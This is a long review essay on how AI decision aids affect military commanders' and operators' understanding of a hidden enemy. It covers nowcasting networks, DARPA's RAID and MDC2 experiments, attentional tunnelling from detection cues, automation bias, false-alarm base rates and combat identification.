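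The network found bases, mines and fixed defences well but mobile forces poorly, and mobile forces are probably what a commander most wants to find. Its accuracy on hidden units began above 0.6 and fell below 0.3 as games went on. Sanchez Hernandez and colleagues had also built in a memory for earlier moments but could not get the network to learn anything useful from them. In effect, its estimates were based on a single moment of the game and what is usually hidden at such a moment.

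These maps are also limited in how they express doubt. Training rewarded a small squared error in each cell, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If one tank is equally likely to be in either of two valleys, the best prediction is half a tank in each. Two tanks, one in each valley with an independent 50 per cent chance of being there, would produce the same map. A commander deciding whether both valleys could hold an ambush at the same time would want to distinguish these cases. A second version of the network gave a confidence level for each cell, and its errors were larger on average where confidence was lower. However, it located hidden units less accurately than the first version, at 0.31, and hidden mines no better than the mirror rule.

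Errors can also grow when one estimate feeds another. The team trained a separate classifier to recognise which of seven strategies the enemy was using, such as massing aircraft or attacking very early. Given true information about the enemy, it was right 57 per cent of the time overall, but only 30 per cent in the first two minutes, when a warning would be most valuable, and 81 per cent after ten minutes. The researchers then gave a simplified version of the classifier the nowcast instead of the true information. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false identifications and is 1 at best, fell from 0.49 to 0.015, and it labelled every opponent as making an all-out early attack. Sanchez Hernandez and colleagues expect that training the classifier on nowcast data would help. Until someone does that, a nowcast that looks reasonable on a map may be useless for judging the enemy's intentions.

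Ten experienced gamers then watched video segments of the system and rated its usability and their trust in it. The interface included a view of the enemy's true positions, which no commander would have. The study did not test whether the display helped people know where the enemy was.

All these networks learn from the opponents in their training data. The StarCraft II games came from practised players, and the team warns that the model may do worse against people who know the game less well. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) addresses the same problem in Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the rank of the other side's pieces. The network in its program, Ataraxos, learned to guess hidden pieces by training on games the program played against itself. Because humans may play very differently, the developers randomly switched off parts of the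 network during training, a standard way to stop a network from depending too closely on its examples. This may help with unfamiliar positions, but the network still has no examples of how an unfamiliar opponent plays.

Some strong game-playing programs never produce an estimate that a person could inspect. *SkyNet* (2026) explains that keeping a full belief over hidden states improves play but takes a lot of computation, and that a lighter option is to let the network's internal state serve as the belief. This works for a program that makes its own moves, but an operator needs to be able to read the program's belief.

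Forecasting tools have also been used in real operations. *Raven Sentry* describes an AI system that gave American intelligence analysts in Afghanistan predictions of where attacks would take place. It was meant to help them process large volumes of information faster, and speed is easier to demonstrate than a better understanding of the enemy.

### Assistants that summarise reports

A language-model assistant takes in text, such as patrol reports, intercepts or security alerts, and generates a summary or answers a question. This suits intelligence work because much of the evidence is written. But the assistant does not keep a probability for every sector unless someone builds that into it, and a fluent summary can leave out information an estimator needs.

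In the four-sector example, after the drone has found nothing in A, two reports might arrive that place the unit in B. A summary might then read "two sources place the unit in B". If the reports are independent and each is as reliable as the signals in Burns's test, the probability of B rises from 42 to 87 per cent. If the second source only repeated the first, it should rise to 68 per cent. The summary doesn't show which is the case. It also leaves out that nobody has searched C or D, because no one reports a search that didn't take place. An assistant could keep track of sources and unsearched areas, but its developers would have to specify and test this.

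Recent tests mostly measure whether AI systems act well or quickly. *RTSGameBench* (2026) asks models that process images and text to destroy a target inside a fortified base hidden by fog. The model has to infer the defences from what it has seen and choose suitable forces. For example, an air assault is a poor choice against strong anti-air defences. The model wins if it destroys the target within ten minutes. This is a sensible test of how well a model plays, but it does not isolate how well the model estimates the defences, since a model could misjudge them and still win with a large enough army, or lose despite a good estimate.

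The US Air Force has held a series of trials in which AI tools advise battle staff. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, the machines in the second trial, in August 2025, produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of humans alone. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* adds that officials were enthusiastic, but that the algorithms could still propose bad or nonsensical options that people had to catch. To catch a bad option, officers need to understand the situation independently of the machine, and the number of options generated does not show whether they had that understanding.

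### RAID: software against a staff of four

The fullest comparison between a machine and people who estimate a hidden enemy is nearly twenty years old. It comes from RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), the programme behind the location-error measure described earlier. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran RAID from 2004 to 2008. The programme predates today's neural networks and language models and relied on game-solving methods, hand-built models and probability.

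An earlier planning program, CADET, shows why its developers wanted more than plausible output. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes a test in which nine officers graded battle plans without knowing whether CADET or human staff had written them. CADET averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the humans 4.4, an insignificant difference, and a plan took about 0.4 person-hours with CADET against 16 without it. CADET did not look ahead, although its plans appeared to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead. It applied rules that attached a likely enemy reaction to each action and a counteraction to each reaction, and it could not reason about deception. Kott and Ownby call the apparent foresight largely an illusion, and experienced officers could not tell from the plans how little reasoning about the enemy had gone into them.

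The Adversarial Reasoning Module, one of RAID's two main modules, predicted what the enemy would do. One part of it linked a team's observed behaviour to probable emotions and goals, then simulated many possible futures. Another part modelled the battle as a game and searched for good moves for both sides, since each side's best move depends on the other's. The moves it found for the friendly force became recommendations to the commander.

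The Deception Reasoning Module looked for feints, decoys and concealed forces and passed the probable positions of unseen enemies to the first module. One method the programme considered was to identify which explanation of the evidence would benefit the enemy most if the friendly side believed it. Another was to compare current evidence with earlier expectations and look for differences that nothing else explained.

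### The first phase, with nothing concealed

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005. In a simulated city, a friendly "Blue" force of 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles fought a "Red" force of 20 insurgent teams. Experienced wargamers controlled Red and could use any tactics. In games of about two hours, Blue had to attack or defend buildings, or withdraw to a meeting point.

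For each scenario, the same Blue commander played two games, one with RAID and one with a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts. The games were several days apart, and their order varied. Red did not know whether Blue was using RAID or the staff and, in interviews afterwards, could not tell. Every 15 minutes the organisers paused the battle and gave the commander new predictions for the next half-hour, along with recommendations.

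Both sides could see all forces throughout this phase, so the experiments tested forecasts of visible enemies, not the ability to find hidden ones. On average, the staff's predictions of where enemy teams would go were twice as far off as RAID's. Organisers had told some Red teams to act out emotions such as low morale. RAID generally identified the same teams as the staff, but 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game it identified a "cowardly" team on Blue's flank, so the commander decided not to reinforce that side, and the team never attacked. Both RAID and the staff had more trouble with feints. Red attempted nine, of which RAID identified four and the staff three.

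The score for each game combined mission progress, enemies killed, friendly losses and collateral casualties. Games with RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, RAID games averaged 75.5 points and staff games 72.3, with a standard deviation of 10.

These differences are too small to show that RAID was better. If the two kinds of support were equally good, RAID would still win at least 11 of 18 pairs about 24 per cent of the time. Ownby and Kott give the statistical significance of the points difference as 81 per cent. This usually means that a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in five, while researchers normally require one in twenty. It is fair to conclude that commanders did about as well with the software as with four experienced assistants. That was the programme's goal for the phase, and it is useful because a commander at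 this level would not normally have such a staff during a battle.

### Later games with a hidden enemy

Kott and Milks describe later experiments in which Blue started with information on only about 20 to 25 per cent of the Red force, rather than a full view. During the game, Blue received only what its soldiers and sensors could plausibly report, such as fighters on a roof 400 metres away or machine-gun fire from a window. Red concealed itself, laid ambushes and used deception. The Blue commander again had either a human staff or RAID, and both received the same reports.

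RAID estimated enemy positions more accurately than the staff did. Location error is the radius within which estimates cover half of the real enemy positions. It was 76 metres or less in 60 per cent of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less in the same share of the staff's. It was 50 metres or less in 33.9 per cent of RAID's estimates and 9.6 per cent of the staff's. Both RAID and the staff improved as the games went on.

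This is better evidence about a hidden adversary than the first phase provides, and the gap between the software and the staff is large. Timing may explain part of it. The software logged a position for each enemy unit every minute. The staff had to draw their estimates with a data-collection tool while also advising the commander, and did so about every 15 minutes. If the analysis compared an older staff drawing with current positions, it would count any enemy movement since the drawing as staff error. A human staff in a real battle would have the same difficulty, so the software could have a practical advantage even if it was no better at reasoning from the evidence.

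Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, attribute the difference mainly to how people handle evidence. They report that staff often fixed on a pattern they had learned earlier and discounted signs that it no longer applied, so a quick and inventive Red force could cause them to make gross errors. In interviews after the first phase, participants had offered a simpler explanation, that RAID kept track of every team and was not distracted by single events. Staff who conferred more also tended to produce worse estimates. Kott and colleagues suggest that conferring used up attention, although a confusing battle could equally have caused both more discussion and worse estimates.

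The US Army tested RAID with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, where a company commander used it from a command vehicle. In 2007 and 2008, public reports described the Army as adopting RAID for its command and intelligence systems.

### What the commander believed

RAID's experiments compared the software with a human staff. The published accounts describe no test of whether it improved the commander's own situation awareness, such as pausing the exercise to ask the commander where the enemy was, as SAGAT does.

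Kott and colleagues blur this distinction in their later summary, which describes the error as the distance between an enemy's actual location and the location "as perceived or projected by the Blue commander". But Kott and Milks, who describe the data collection in detail, say that the researchers logged the staff's estimates in one set of games and RAID's in the other. In the RAID games, the commander saw an estimate only when he pressed a button, typically every 5 to 15 minutes. The log did not show whether he remembered the estimate, misread it or disagreed with it.

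The battle scores don't show how well commanders understood the enemy either. To make sure that the RAID games reflected RAID's output, Ownby and Kott required first-phase commanders to follow its general recommendations and to deviate only as needed to carry them out. A commander could therefore score well by doing what the software advised without understanding the enemy. The rule also meant that the games couldn't test whether commanders would have recognised and rejected bad advice. In interviews, commanders credited RAID's more accurate predictions and its detailed suggestions about timing, but these opinions about the tool don't show how accurate the commanders' own picture was.

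Kott and colleagues also found that battle scores were better when the estimates were more accurate. Good estimates may have improved the scores, but an easy battle could also produce both a good estimate and a good score. To find out what the software adds to a person's knowledge, researchers would need to question at least three groups of commanders: one working alone, one with the software, and one with a staff. A fourth group with both the software and a staff would be closer to how an army would use the software, and would show whether people catch its errors.

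### MDC2: available information and understanding

Another DARPA programme, Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control (MDC2), ran from 2004 to 2007 and looked more directly at what commanders understood. The Army was considering a force of fast, lightly armoured vehicles that would rely on drones and ground sensors to find the enemy at a distance, and DARPA wanted to know whether commanders could absorb that much information. Soldiers in mock-up vehicles fought simulated battles against a trained opposing team. Software combined the sensor data into one shared picture of the battlefield.

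The researchers recorded the true state of the battle, the information available to Blue, and how much of that information the soldiers appeared to understand. Kott and colleagues report that commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. They often dismissed or misread correct reports, and a common cause seemed to be holding on to an earlier belief. Commanders who overestimated the threat slowed down to collect more information than they needed, while those who underestimated it ran into the enemy unprepared.

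The 60 per cent figure rests partly on the researchers' judgement of what soldiers said and did, which is less certain than asking them questions with known answers. It also covers only people who had the advanced displays, so it does not measure whether they would have understood more or less without them. Still, it separates having the right information from understanding it, which the RAID results combine. The right information was on the screen or in the system, but in roughly two cases out of five the commander drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a more accurate nowcast would not necessarily fix that.

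Commanders also overestimated how complete their picture was. Kott and colleagues suspect that the sensors and displays encouraged a feeling that they could see everything. Commanders had trouble keeping track of which areas the sensors had covered and when, and they commonly failed to notice gaps in coverage. Those gaps made ambushes more likely. Commanders treated unsearched areas as though a search had found them empty. In the four-sector example, the probabilities for C and D should rise each time the drone finds nothing in A, but an empty patch of map looks the same whether or not anyone has searched it.

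More than half of the commanders' decisions were aimed at getting more information. Talking to colleagues did not reliably help them interpret it. Of seven discussions in one experiment, three improved the commander's understanding, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two reinforced a mistaken view.

In a later experiment on command decisions, Marusich (2016) found that giving people more information did not necessarily improve their decisions, even when all of it was accurate and relevant to the task. The extra information could even reduce their situation awareness and their trust in teammates.

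## Perception: what automated cues make the operator see and miss

Operators have to notice a contact before they can interpret it. A detection cue, such as a box around a shape in drone video, usually helps them find the marked object sooner. They may also look less at the unmarked parts of the scene, which could be more dangerous.

### How a cue changes a search

Warden's (2024) dissertation on cues in head-mounted displays, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, starts from a simple model of unaided search. People inspect objects one at a time and stop when they find the target. Suppose a scene contains *N* other objects, each inspection takes *t* seconds and responding takes *a* seconds. The average search then lasts *a* + *tN*/2, because people find the target about halfway through. If there is no target, they have to inspect everything, which takes *a* + *tN*. A cue that is always right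 leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to *a* + *t*.

If a person needs a quarter of a second to check each of 48 objects and one second to respond, a search takes 7 seconds on average without a cue and 1.25 seconds with one. Without the cue, the person would have spent the extra 5.75 seconds looking at other objects.

A cue can make an operator miss a second target that it doesn't mark. Suppose the operator stops searching after finding one target. Without the cue, an operator who searches in random order will find the unmarked target first half the time. With the cue, the operator goes straight to the marked target and always misses the other one.

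Real searches are less orderly than the model's. A bright object draws the eye at once, and a trained soldier knows where a tank is likely to be. People also look around while following a cue, so the loss should be smaller than the model implies.

### The nuclear device beside the tank

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull measured the loss in a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998). Sixteen people, half of them military, sat in a room-sized display with hilly terrain on its walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. They had to find land mines and camouflaged tanks and soldiers, and report the bearing of each. An arrow, which was always right, pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but never to a soldier.

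On one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to the device, but the researchers told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else, and they gave it more contrast with the background than the other targets had.

The benefit of the cue is clearest for the mines, because the same object appeared both with and without an arrow. Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, but there was no reliable difference in detection accuracy.

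Participants found the nuclear device 72 per cent of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53 per cent of the time when it was near a cued tank. Yeh and colleagues call this effect of cueing cognitive tunnelling, though later researchers usually call it attentional tunnelling. Participants found almost all of the tanks and soldiers, which were less important and harder to see than the device, so their expectations mattered more than the priorities they had been given.

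Even a correct cue can do this kind of harm. A navy could test a detection aid, find no errors, and still have operators who became worse at noticing the most important contact.

Some of the 19-point difference may come from participants stopping early rather than failing to see what was in front of them. The search in each trial ended as soon as a participant reported one object, so someone who followed the arrow to the tank and pressed the button had no further chance to see the device a few degrees away. A scout in the field could keep looking, although one with another cue waiting might not.

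Even so, participants sometimes failed to detect a target that passed through their field of view. They also remembered the scene poorly. After each block of 20 trials, they had to pick, from four pictures, the one that showed the targets they had found and reported minutes earlier in their correct places. They were right about half the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and the military participants did better than the civilians.

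Warden tested a rare, uncued, high-priority target again in three settings: a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset, and a moving scene in virtual reality. Cues greatly reduced errors in finding the routine target. When a cue marked the routine target, people made slightly more errors on the priority target in all three experiments, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the pooled analysis of 119 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the cue's effect on priority-target errors ran from 1 percentage point fewer to 10 points more.

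The 19-point loss from 1998 lies well outside that range. Warden notes that the priority target appeared on few trials, which makes a real effect harder to detect, but an effect as large as the earlier one would probably have shown up. A correct cue can evidently draw attention away from a more serious threat nearby, but how often this happens seems to depend on the task. The 1998 figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for sonar operators or imagery analysts.

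### Cues that are sometimes wrong

The arrow in the 1998 experiment was always correct, but all real detectors make mistakes. In about 1980, the psychologist Michael Posner had studied imperfect cues using simple displays in which a cue marked the correct location 80 per cent of the time. According to Warden, people did better after a correct cue and worse after an incorrect one.

In Yeh and Wickens's *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets. Some of the targets were cued, and the cues were either always right or right 75 per cent of the time. Cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) adds that people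 found more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cue was only partly reliable.

Operators who know that a cue sometimes fails look around more, which protects them against surprises but slows them down. As a detector becomes more accurate, its operators may search more narrowly, which makes the remaining surprises harder to catch.

The drone experiment also varied how realistic the terrain looked. More realistic imagery made people rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) also compares people who steered through the terrain with people who did not. Yeh found that neither realism nor steering directly changed trust in the display.

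Warden's participants often followed wrong cues. Depending on the experiment, their error rates were 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations higher when the cue was wrong than when it was right, a very large difference in research of this kind. They also took longer with wrong cues, so at least some of them seem to have checked before answering.

Warden found that searches were faster and more accurate overall with paired cues, such as an arrow giving the general direction and a marker at the exact spot, than with single cues. When the automation was wrong, however, pairs led to slightly more errors than single cues (about 0.15 standard deviations).

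Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search a room for one object among 48, with or without cues in an augmented-reality headset. Warden's later dissertation cites this study and others for the finding that people follow mistaken cues more readily when the cues look more realistic. An arrow that appears to touch an object leaves little doubt about which object it indicates, even when it points to the wrong one.

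### People who ignore a good aid

Operators can also underuse a cue. In three experiments published in 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues had nearly 275 students look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain. The researchers studied how useful people thought an aid was and whether they treated a machine's advice differently from a person's.

The students tended to rely on themselves. In questionnaires they favoured automated aids over human ones, but in practice they were more likely to ignore a machine's help than a person's. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that people expect automation to be almost perfect, so they notice a machine's mistake more than the same mistake by a colleague and stop using the aid.

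The group's later experiments on the same task fit this account. People trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Those who were told in advance why the aid might err continued to trust it, but the explanation increased trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

The type of advice may explain why these students ignored an aid while Warden's participants followed bad cues. An arrow or a box shows people where to look, and following it takes almost no effort. In the camouflage task, the aid indicated only whether a soldier was present. If it reported a soldier and a student saw only bushes, the student would probably think the aid was wrong, even if a soldier was there. Good camouflage makes this worse, because a detector is most useful when a person cannot see what it has detected.

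### Obeying an alarm and trusting silence

A detector that watches continuously affects an operator's attention both when it raises an alarm and when it does not. Researchers often call it compliance when the operator leaves other work to look at what set off an alarm, and reliance when the operator carries on with other work because no alarm has sounded. This use of "reliance" is narrower than in studies of advice.

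An operator can respond promptly to a detector's alarms without trusting it to catch everything, and vice versa. One sonar technician might investigate every alarm at once but keep scanning the raw plot between alarms because they suspect the detector misses things. Another might leave the plot alone for an hour but respond slowly when an alarm sounds because whales caused the last twenty.

The main effect of false alarms is that people who have checked many and found nothing start to respond late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. When the detector misses a threat, operators mainly lose confidence that no alarm means no threat. A crew that discovers the detector missed a submarine will probably go back to watching the raw display and do worse on other tasks.

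Designers can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa, because both depend on the threshold at which the system raises an alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (Human Factors, 2007) observes that designers tend to set the threshold low because they assume misses cost more than false alarms, and warns that the resulting false alarms can lead operators to ignore the advice altogether. If that happens, the low threshold prevents no misses, because nobody acts on the alarms.

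Operators facing a hidden opponent can often recognise a false alarm within minutes by looking at what caused it, but they may never find out about a miss, such as a submarine that passes undetected. Their experience therefore gives them more reason to doubt an alarm than the absence of one, even if the detector misses a good share of what is there.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that complacency and automation bias are overlapping problems in which attention plays a central role. Complacency here roughly means failing to check a machine that seems to be working, and automation bias means letting its cue replace one's own search for evidence. An operator who misses an adversary because the system gave no alert has stopped searching independently, as has one who follows a cue to the wrong place.

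### What an alarm is worth when targets are rare

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose it scans 10,000 aerial images, 100 of which contain a hidden missile launcher. If it flags 90 per cent of those 100 images and 5 per cent of the other 9,900, it gives 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms are true.

The absence of an alarm is much more reliable than an alarm, mostly because launchers are rare. The 9,415 images without an alarm contain 10 launchers, or about one in 940. But even a broken detector that never gave an alarm would be right on 99 per cent of the 10,000 images.

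Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more launchers. The table shows the same detector at four thresholds, assuming that its scores for images with and without launchers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Setting | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 99 | 1 | 2,715 | 3.5% |
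| As in the example | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Stricter | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% |
| Very strict | 43 | 57 | 10 | 81% |

An operator would probably take the strictest version's alarms seriously, but that version misses more than half of the launchers. Adding a second detector with the same error rates helps more than changing the threshold. If the second detector also flags an image that the first has flagged, the chance of a launcher rises from 15 to about 77 per cent. This assumes that the detectors err independently, which two programs analysing the same photograph probably would not.

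At these rates, an operator gets little encouragement to stay attentive over a long watch. With a new image every ten seconds, an eight-hour watch brings about 170 alarms, of which 26 are true. If each check takes a minute, the operator spends almost two and a half hours on false alarms. About three more launchers appear without triggering an alarm. An operator who carefully re-examined every image that raised no alarm would find a launcher at most once every 2.6 hours, and most people would stop looking long before that.

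Many real targets are far rarer. If one image in 10,000 showed a launcher, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be true.

Targets are much more common in most experiments than on a real watch, because researchers cannot wait days for one to appear. Every trial in the 1998 study contained something to find. If half of the images contained a launcher, about 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be true, and it would be sensible to respond to all of them. Such experiments can therefore overstate how readily operators will respond to alarms on a real watch, where most are false.

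Rarity also makes it hard to say how reliable an aid has to be. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, discusses a 70 per cent reliability threshold from earlier meta-analyses, below which automation interferes rather than helps. Monfort points out that the figure combines many kinds of study and needs further testing before anyone applies it to identifying vehicles on a battlefield. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, examined the same problem for displays that overlay digital imagery on a soldier's view.

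A single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge a detector when targets are rare. The detector in the example classifies 95 per cent of images correctly, while the broken one that never gives an alarm classifies 99 per cent correctly. Buyers need separate detection and false-alarm rates, and need to know roughly how often targets will be present.

### From simulated cues to AI recognition

In the recent experiments, as in the older ones, cues made people faster and people followed wrong cues. The results for unexpected targets are less consistent with the older ones, as Warden found only a weak trend. Warden simulated the cues, and the participants searched desktop and virtual scenes rather than drone or satellite imagery. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how people respond to a cue, but weaker evidence of how an image analyst would work with a trained recognition model.

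Warden notes that automated recognition can fail because of poor lighting or complicated patterns in a scene. Those conditions also make objects hard for people to see. Camouflage netting, for example, may hide an object from both the model and the analyst who is supposed to check the model's output.

Suppose the model misses 10 per cent of launchers and an analyst working alone misses 30 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same launcher only 3 per cent of the time. If the analyst would also miss every launcher that the model misses, the figure is 10 per cent, and the analyst's check catches none of the model's misses. An experiment that spreads machine errors at random across easy and hard pictures will therefore make human checking look more effective than it is likely to be in use.

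A better test would give analysts real drone or satellite images and a working recognition model, and leave the model's mistakes in place. It would also include important objects that the model had never learned to recognise. The nuclear device in the 1998 experiment served this purpose, and an analyst looking for a new type of launcher would face the same problem.

### Places no sensor has covered

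A cue can mark only what a sensor has picked up. Commanders in DARPA's MDC2 exercises tended to treat unsearched ground as empty, and the launcher example shows how large that mistake can be. When the detector flags nothing in an image, the chance that the image contains a launcher falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. For a place that nobody has photographed, the chance is still 1 per cent, more than nine times as high.

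Now suppose that the 10,000 images would cover a whole region, but drones have taken only 9,000 of them. If the launchers are spread evenly, 90 are in the photographed area, where the machine flags 81 and misses 9. The other 10 are in the unphotographed tenth of the region, which therefore contains more than half of the 19 unmarked launchers.

Cues could strengthen the commanders' habit, because every marker draws attention to ground the sensors have already covered. To correct for this, an operator has to know where the drones have been, which a better detector does not show. The calculation also assumes that launchers are spread evenly, but an opponent who knows which ground the drones have skipped can put more launchers there.

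## Comprehension: over-reliance on the machine's account

An operator who has noticed a contact still has to work out what it is and what it is doing. AI systems increasingly supply that answer, as a label such as "hostile", a nowcast of the whole enemy force, or a paragraph summarizing forty reports. The operator can repeat this answer without understanding the situation.

### How an estimate takes the place of understanding

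Software usually reaches a conclusion before the operator does, so its conclusion is often the first one the operator sees. People who start from a given answer tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Cheng and Houben (2026) argue in *Who's Sense is This?*, a position paper without new data, that AI makes anchoring more likely in complicated cases. A person's understanding of such cases starts out vague and sharpens slowly, while an AI system can produce a finished interpretation at once. The person then has no ideas of their own to compare it with. Cheng and Houben draw partly on earlier research into people who solved crimes together, in which those who saw a partner's insight too early could fixate on it before anyone had checked it.

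Reading the evidence afterwards doesn't always reduce an analyst's reliance on the software's estimate. Suppose an analyst has two intercepts that bear on whether an enemy will attack, and each is twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Starting from even odds, the software combines them and reports a probability of 80 per cent. The analyst accepts this, then reads the same two intercepts, as a careful analyst should, sees that both point to an attack and feels surer. Someone who treated them as fresh evidence would count them twice and put the probability at 94 per cent.

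An early answer also reduces the search for other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured this form of automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using a simulated flying task. Students watched gauges, and some had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The students knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to give a prompt, students who had it responded correctly to 59 per cent of events, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

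Operators who do check the machine's account may look for evidence that also fits other explanations. An officer whose display labels a contact a fishing vessel might confirm that it is moving slowly. But a submarine trying to stay quiet also moves slowly, so the officer learns almost nothing from this. A more useful check would look for something a fishing vessel would do that a submerged submarine would not, such as show up on radar.

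A classifier's label can hide how little evidence supports it. A classifier with three labels, friendly, neutral and hostile, will normally output one of them even for a contact unlike anything in its training data, unless its designers have given it a way to abstain. The screen shows the same word, "hostile", whether the classifier had ten good observations or one poor one.

### When following the machine is sensible

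Following a machine that is usually better is over-reliance only when the operator has grounds for doubt. Suppose that a classifier identifies 90 per cent of contacts correctly and an officer working alone identifies 75 per cent. One contact in ten is near a noisy coast, where the classifier's accuracy falls to 40 per cent but the officer's stays at 75. An officer who accepts every label is right 90 per cent of the time, while one who relies on their own judgement near the coast and accepts the labels elsewhere is right 93.5 per cent of the time. The difference may matter more than its size suggests, because all of it comes from the coastal contacts, and a submarine crew trying to hide has good reason to be near the coast. To gain those 3.5 points, the officer has to know where the classifier is weak, which its average accuracy doesn't show.

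How much certainty an operator needs also depends on what they are about to do. A "hostile" label that is right nine times in ten is a good reason to keep watching a contact. But if killing a friend is twenty times as bad as letting an enemy go, firing makes sense only when the probability that the contact is hostile exceeds 20/21, or about 95 per cent, so the label alone is not enough.

### Wrong advice in a command task

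Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested both good and bad advice in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target while keeping up with a second task. They worked unaided and with four kinds of automated support, one that organised the relevant information and three that recommended what to do. The support was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

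People were faster with correct support than with no support. When the support was 80 per cent reliable, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than errors in the organised information did. At 60 per cent reliability, both kinds of error hurt performance.

A likely reason is that people who receive only organised information still have to compare the targets themselves, so they may notice a mistake. A recommendation lets them skip the comparison, and they have more reason to skip it when the recommendations are usually good. As with detection cues, a more accurate aid could make the remaining errors harder to catch. The experiment was small and used simulated aids with errors planted by researchers, whereas an opponent would try to cause errors when they mattered most.

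Wrong advice also seems to do more harm than no advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested a decision aid that worked correctly several times, then failed by giving one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. Both failures reduced accuracy, but the wrong diagnosis reduced it much more. People who are given a wrong answer have little reason to go back to the evidence, as they must when they are given none. The task was industrial process control, with no adversary, but this explanation should carry over. The finding supports designing software that can leave a contact unlabelled.

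### Friend or foe

In one identification aid for infantry, a device on the rifle sends a laser signal and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet replies. According to Bryant (2009) in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence research report, the aid's main drawback is that although a reply identifies a friend, silence could come from an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Without a reply, the aid can report only "unknown", which a soldier under fire, with very little time to look further before deciding whether to shoot, may take to mean "enemy".

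The chance that an "unknown" person is an enemy depends on who is in the area. Suppose a patrol is equally likely to meet any of 100 enemies and 100 friends. If three-quarters of the friends have working transponders, the other 25 will show up as "unknown" along with all the enemies, so the chance that an unknown person is an enemy is 100/125, or 80 per cent. If only half of the transponders work, it is 67 per cent. If 100 civilians without transponders are added to the original case, the chance drops to 44 per cent, even though the device works as well as before.

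Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used calculations of this kind to measure reliance in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. They compared how much evidence a soldier demands before shooting with the best possible threshold. If friends and enemies are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a soldier without an aid should shoot when what they see is more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend. If 80 per cent of the targets an aid labels "unknown" are enemies, that label shifts the odds to four to one in favour of an enemy, so the soldier should hold fire only if what they see is at least four times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy. A soldier who shoots despite stronger signs of a friend is relying on the aid too much, and one who holds fire on weaker signs is relying on it too little.

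In a study Bryant reports, twenty-four people did a simulated shooting task with and without an aid whose reliability varied. Participants who were told how reliable the aid was adjusted their thresholds more appropriately than those who were not told. Those who had to estimate its reliability themselves found this difficult. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not strongly related. Bryant takes this to mean that trust links the two, which is plausible but hard to establish from correlations among so few people.

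Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is takes little effort, and it worked in this experiment. In the field, however, the aid's reliability would change whenever civilians came out onto the street. A soldier who relied on the "80 per cent" figure from training could badly misjudge how far to trust the aid.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a test in which twelve soldiers had to decide quickly whether to engage friendly or threat targets. The researcher varied how well the soldiers could see and how reliable their identification aid was. Neither factor significantly changed how many threats they missed, and using the aid added no practical delay. But with only twelve soldiers, the test was likely to detect only a large effect.

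A person's expectations can have much the same effect as a machine's label. In another experiment that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. Before some of the patrols, they read that there was a general threat in the area. On those patrols, they reported more hostile contacts and were slightly more likely to mistake a friend or neutral for an enemy, but were no better at spotting real enemies. A "hostile" label raises the same expectation about one person, so it may change how a soldier interprets everything that person does next.

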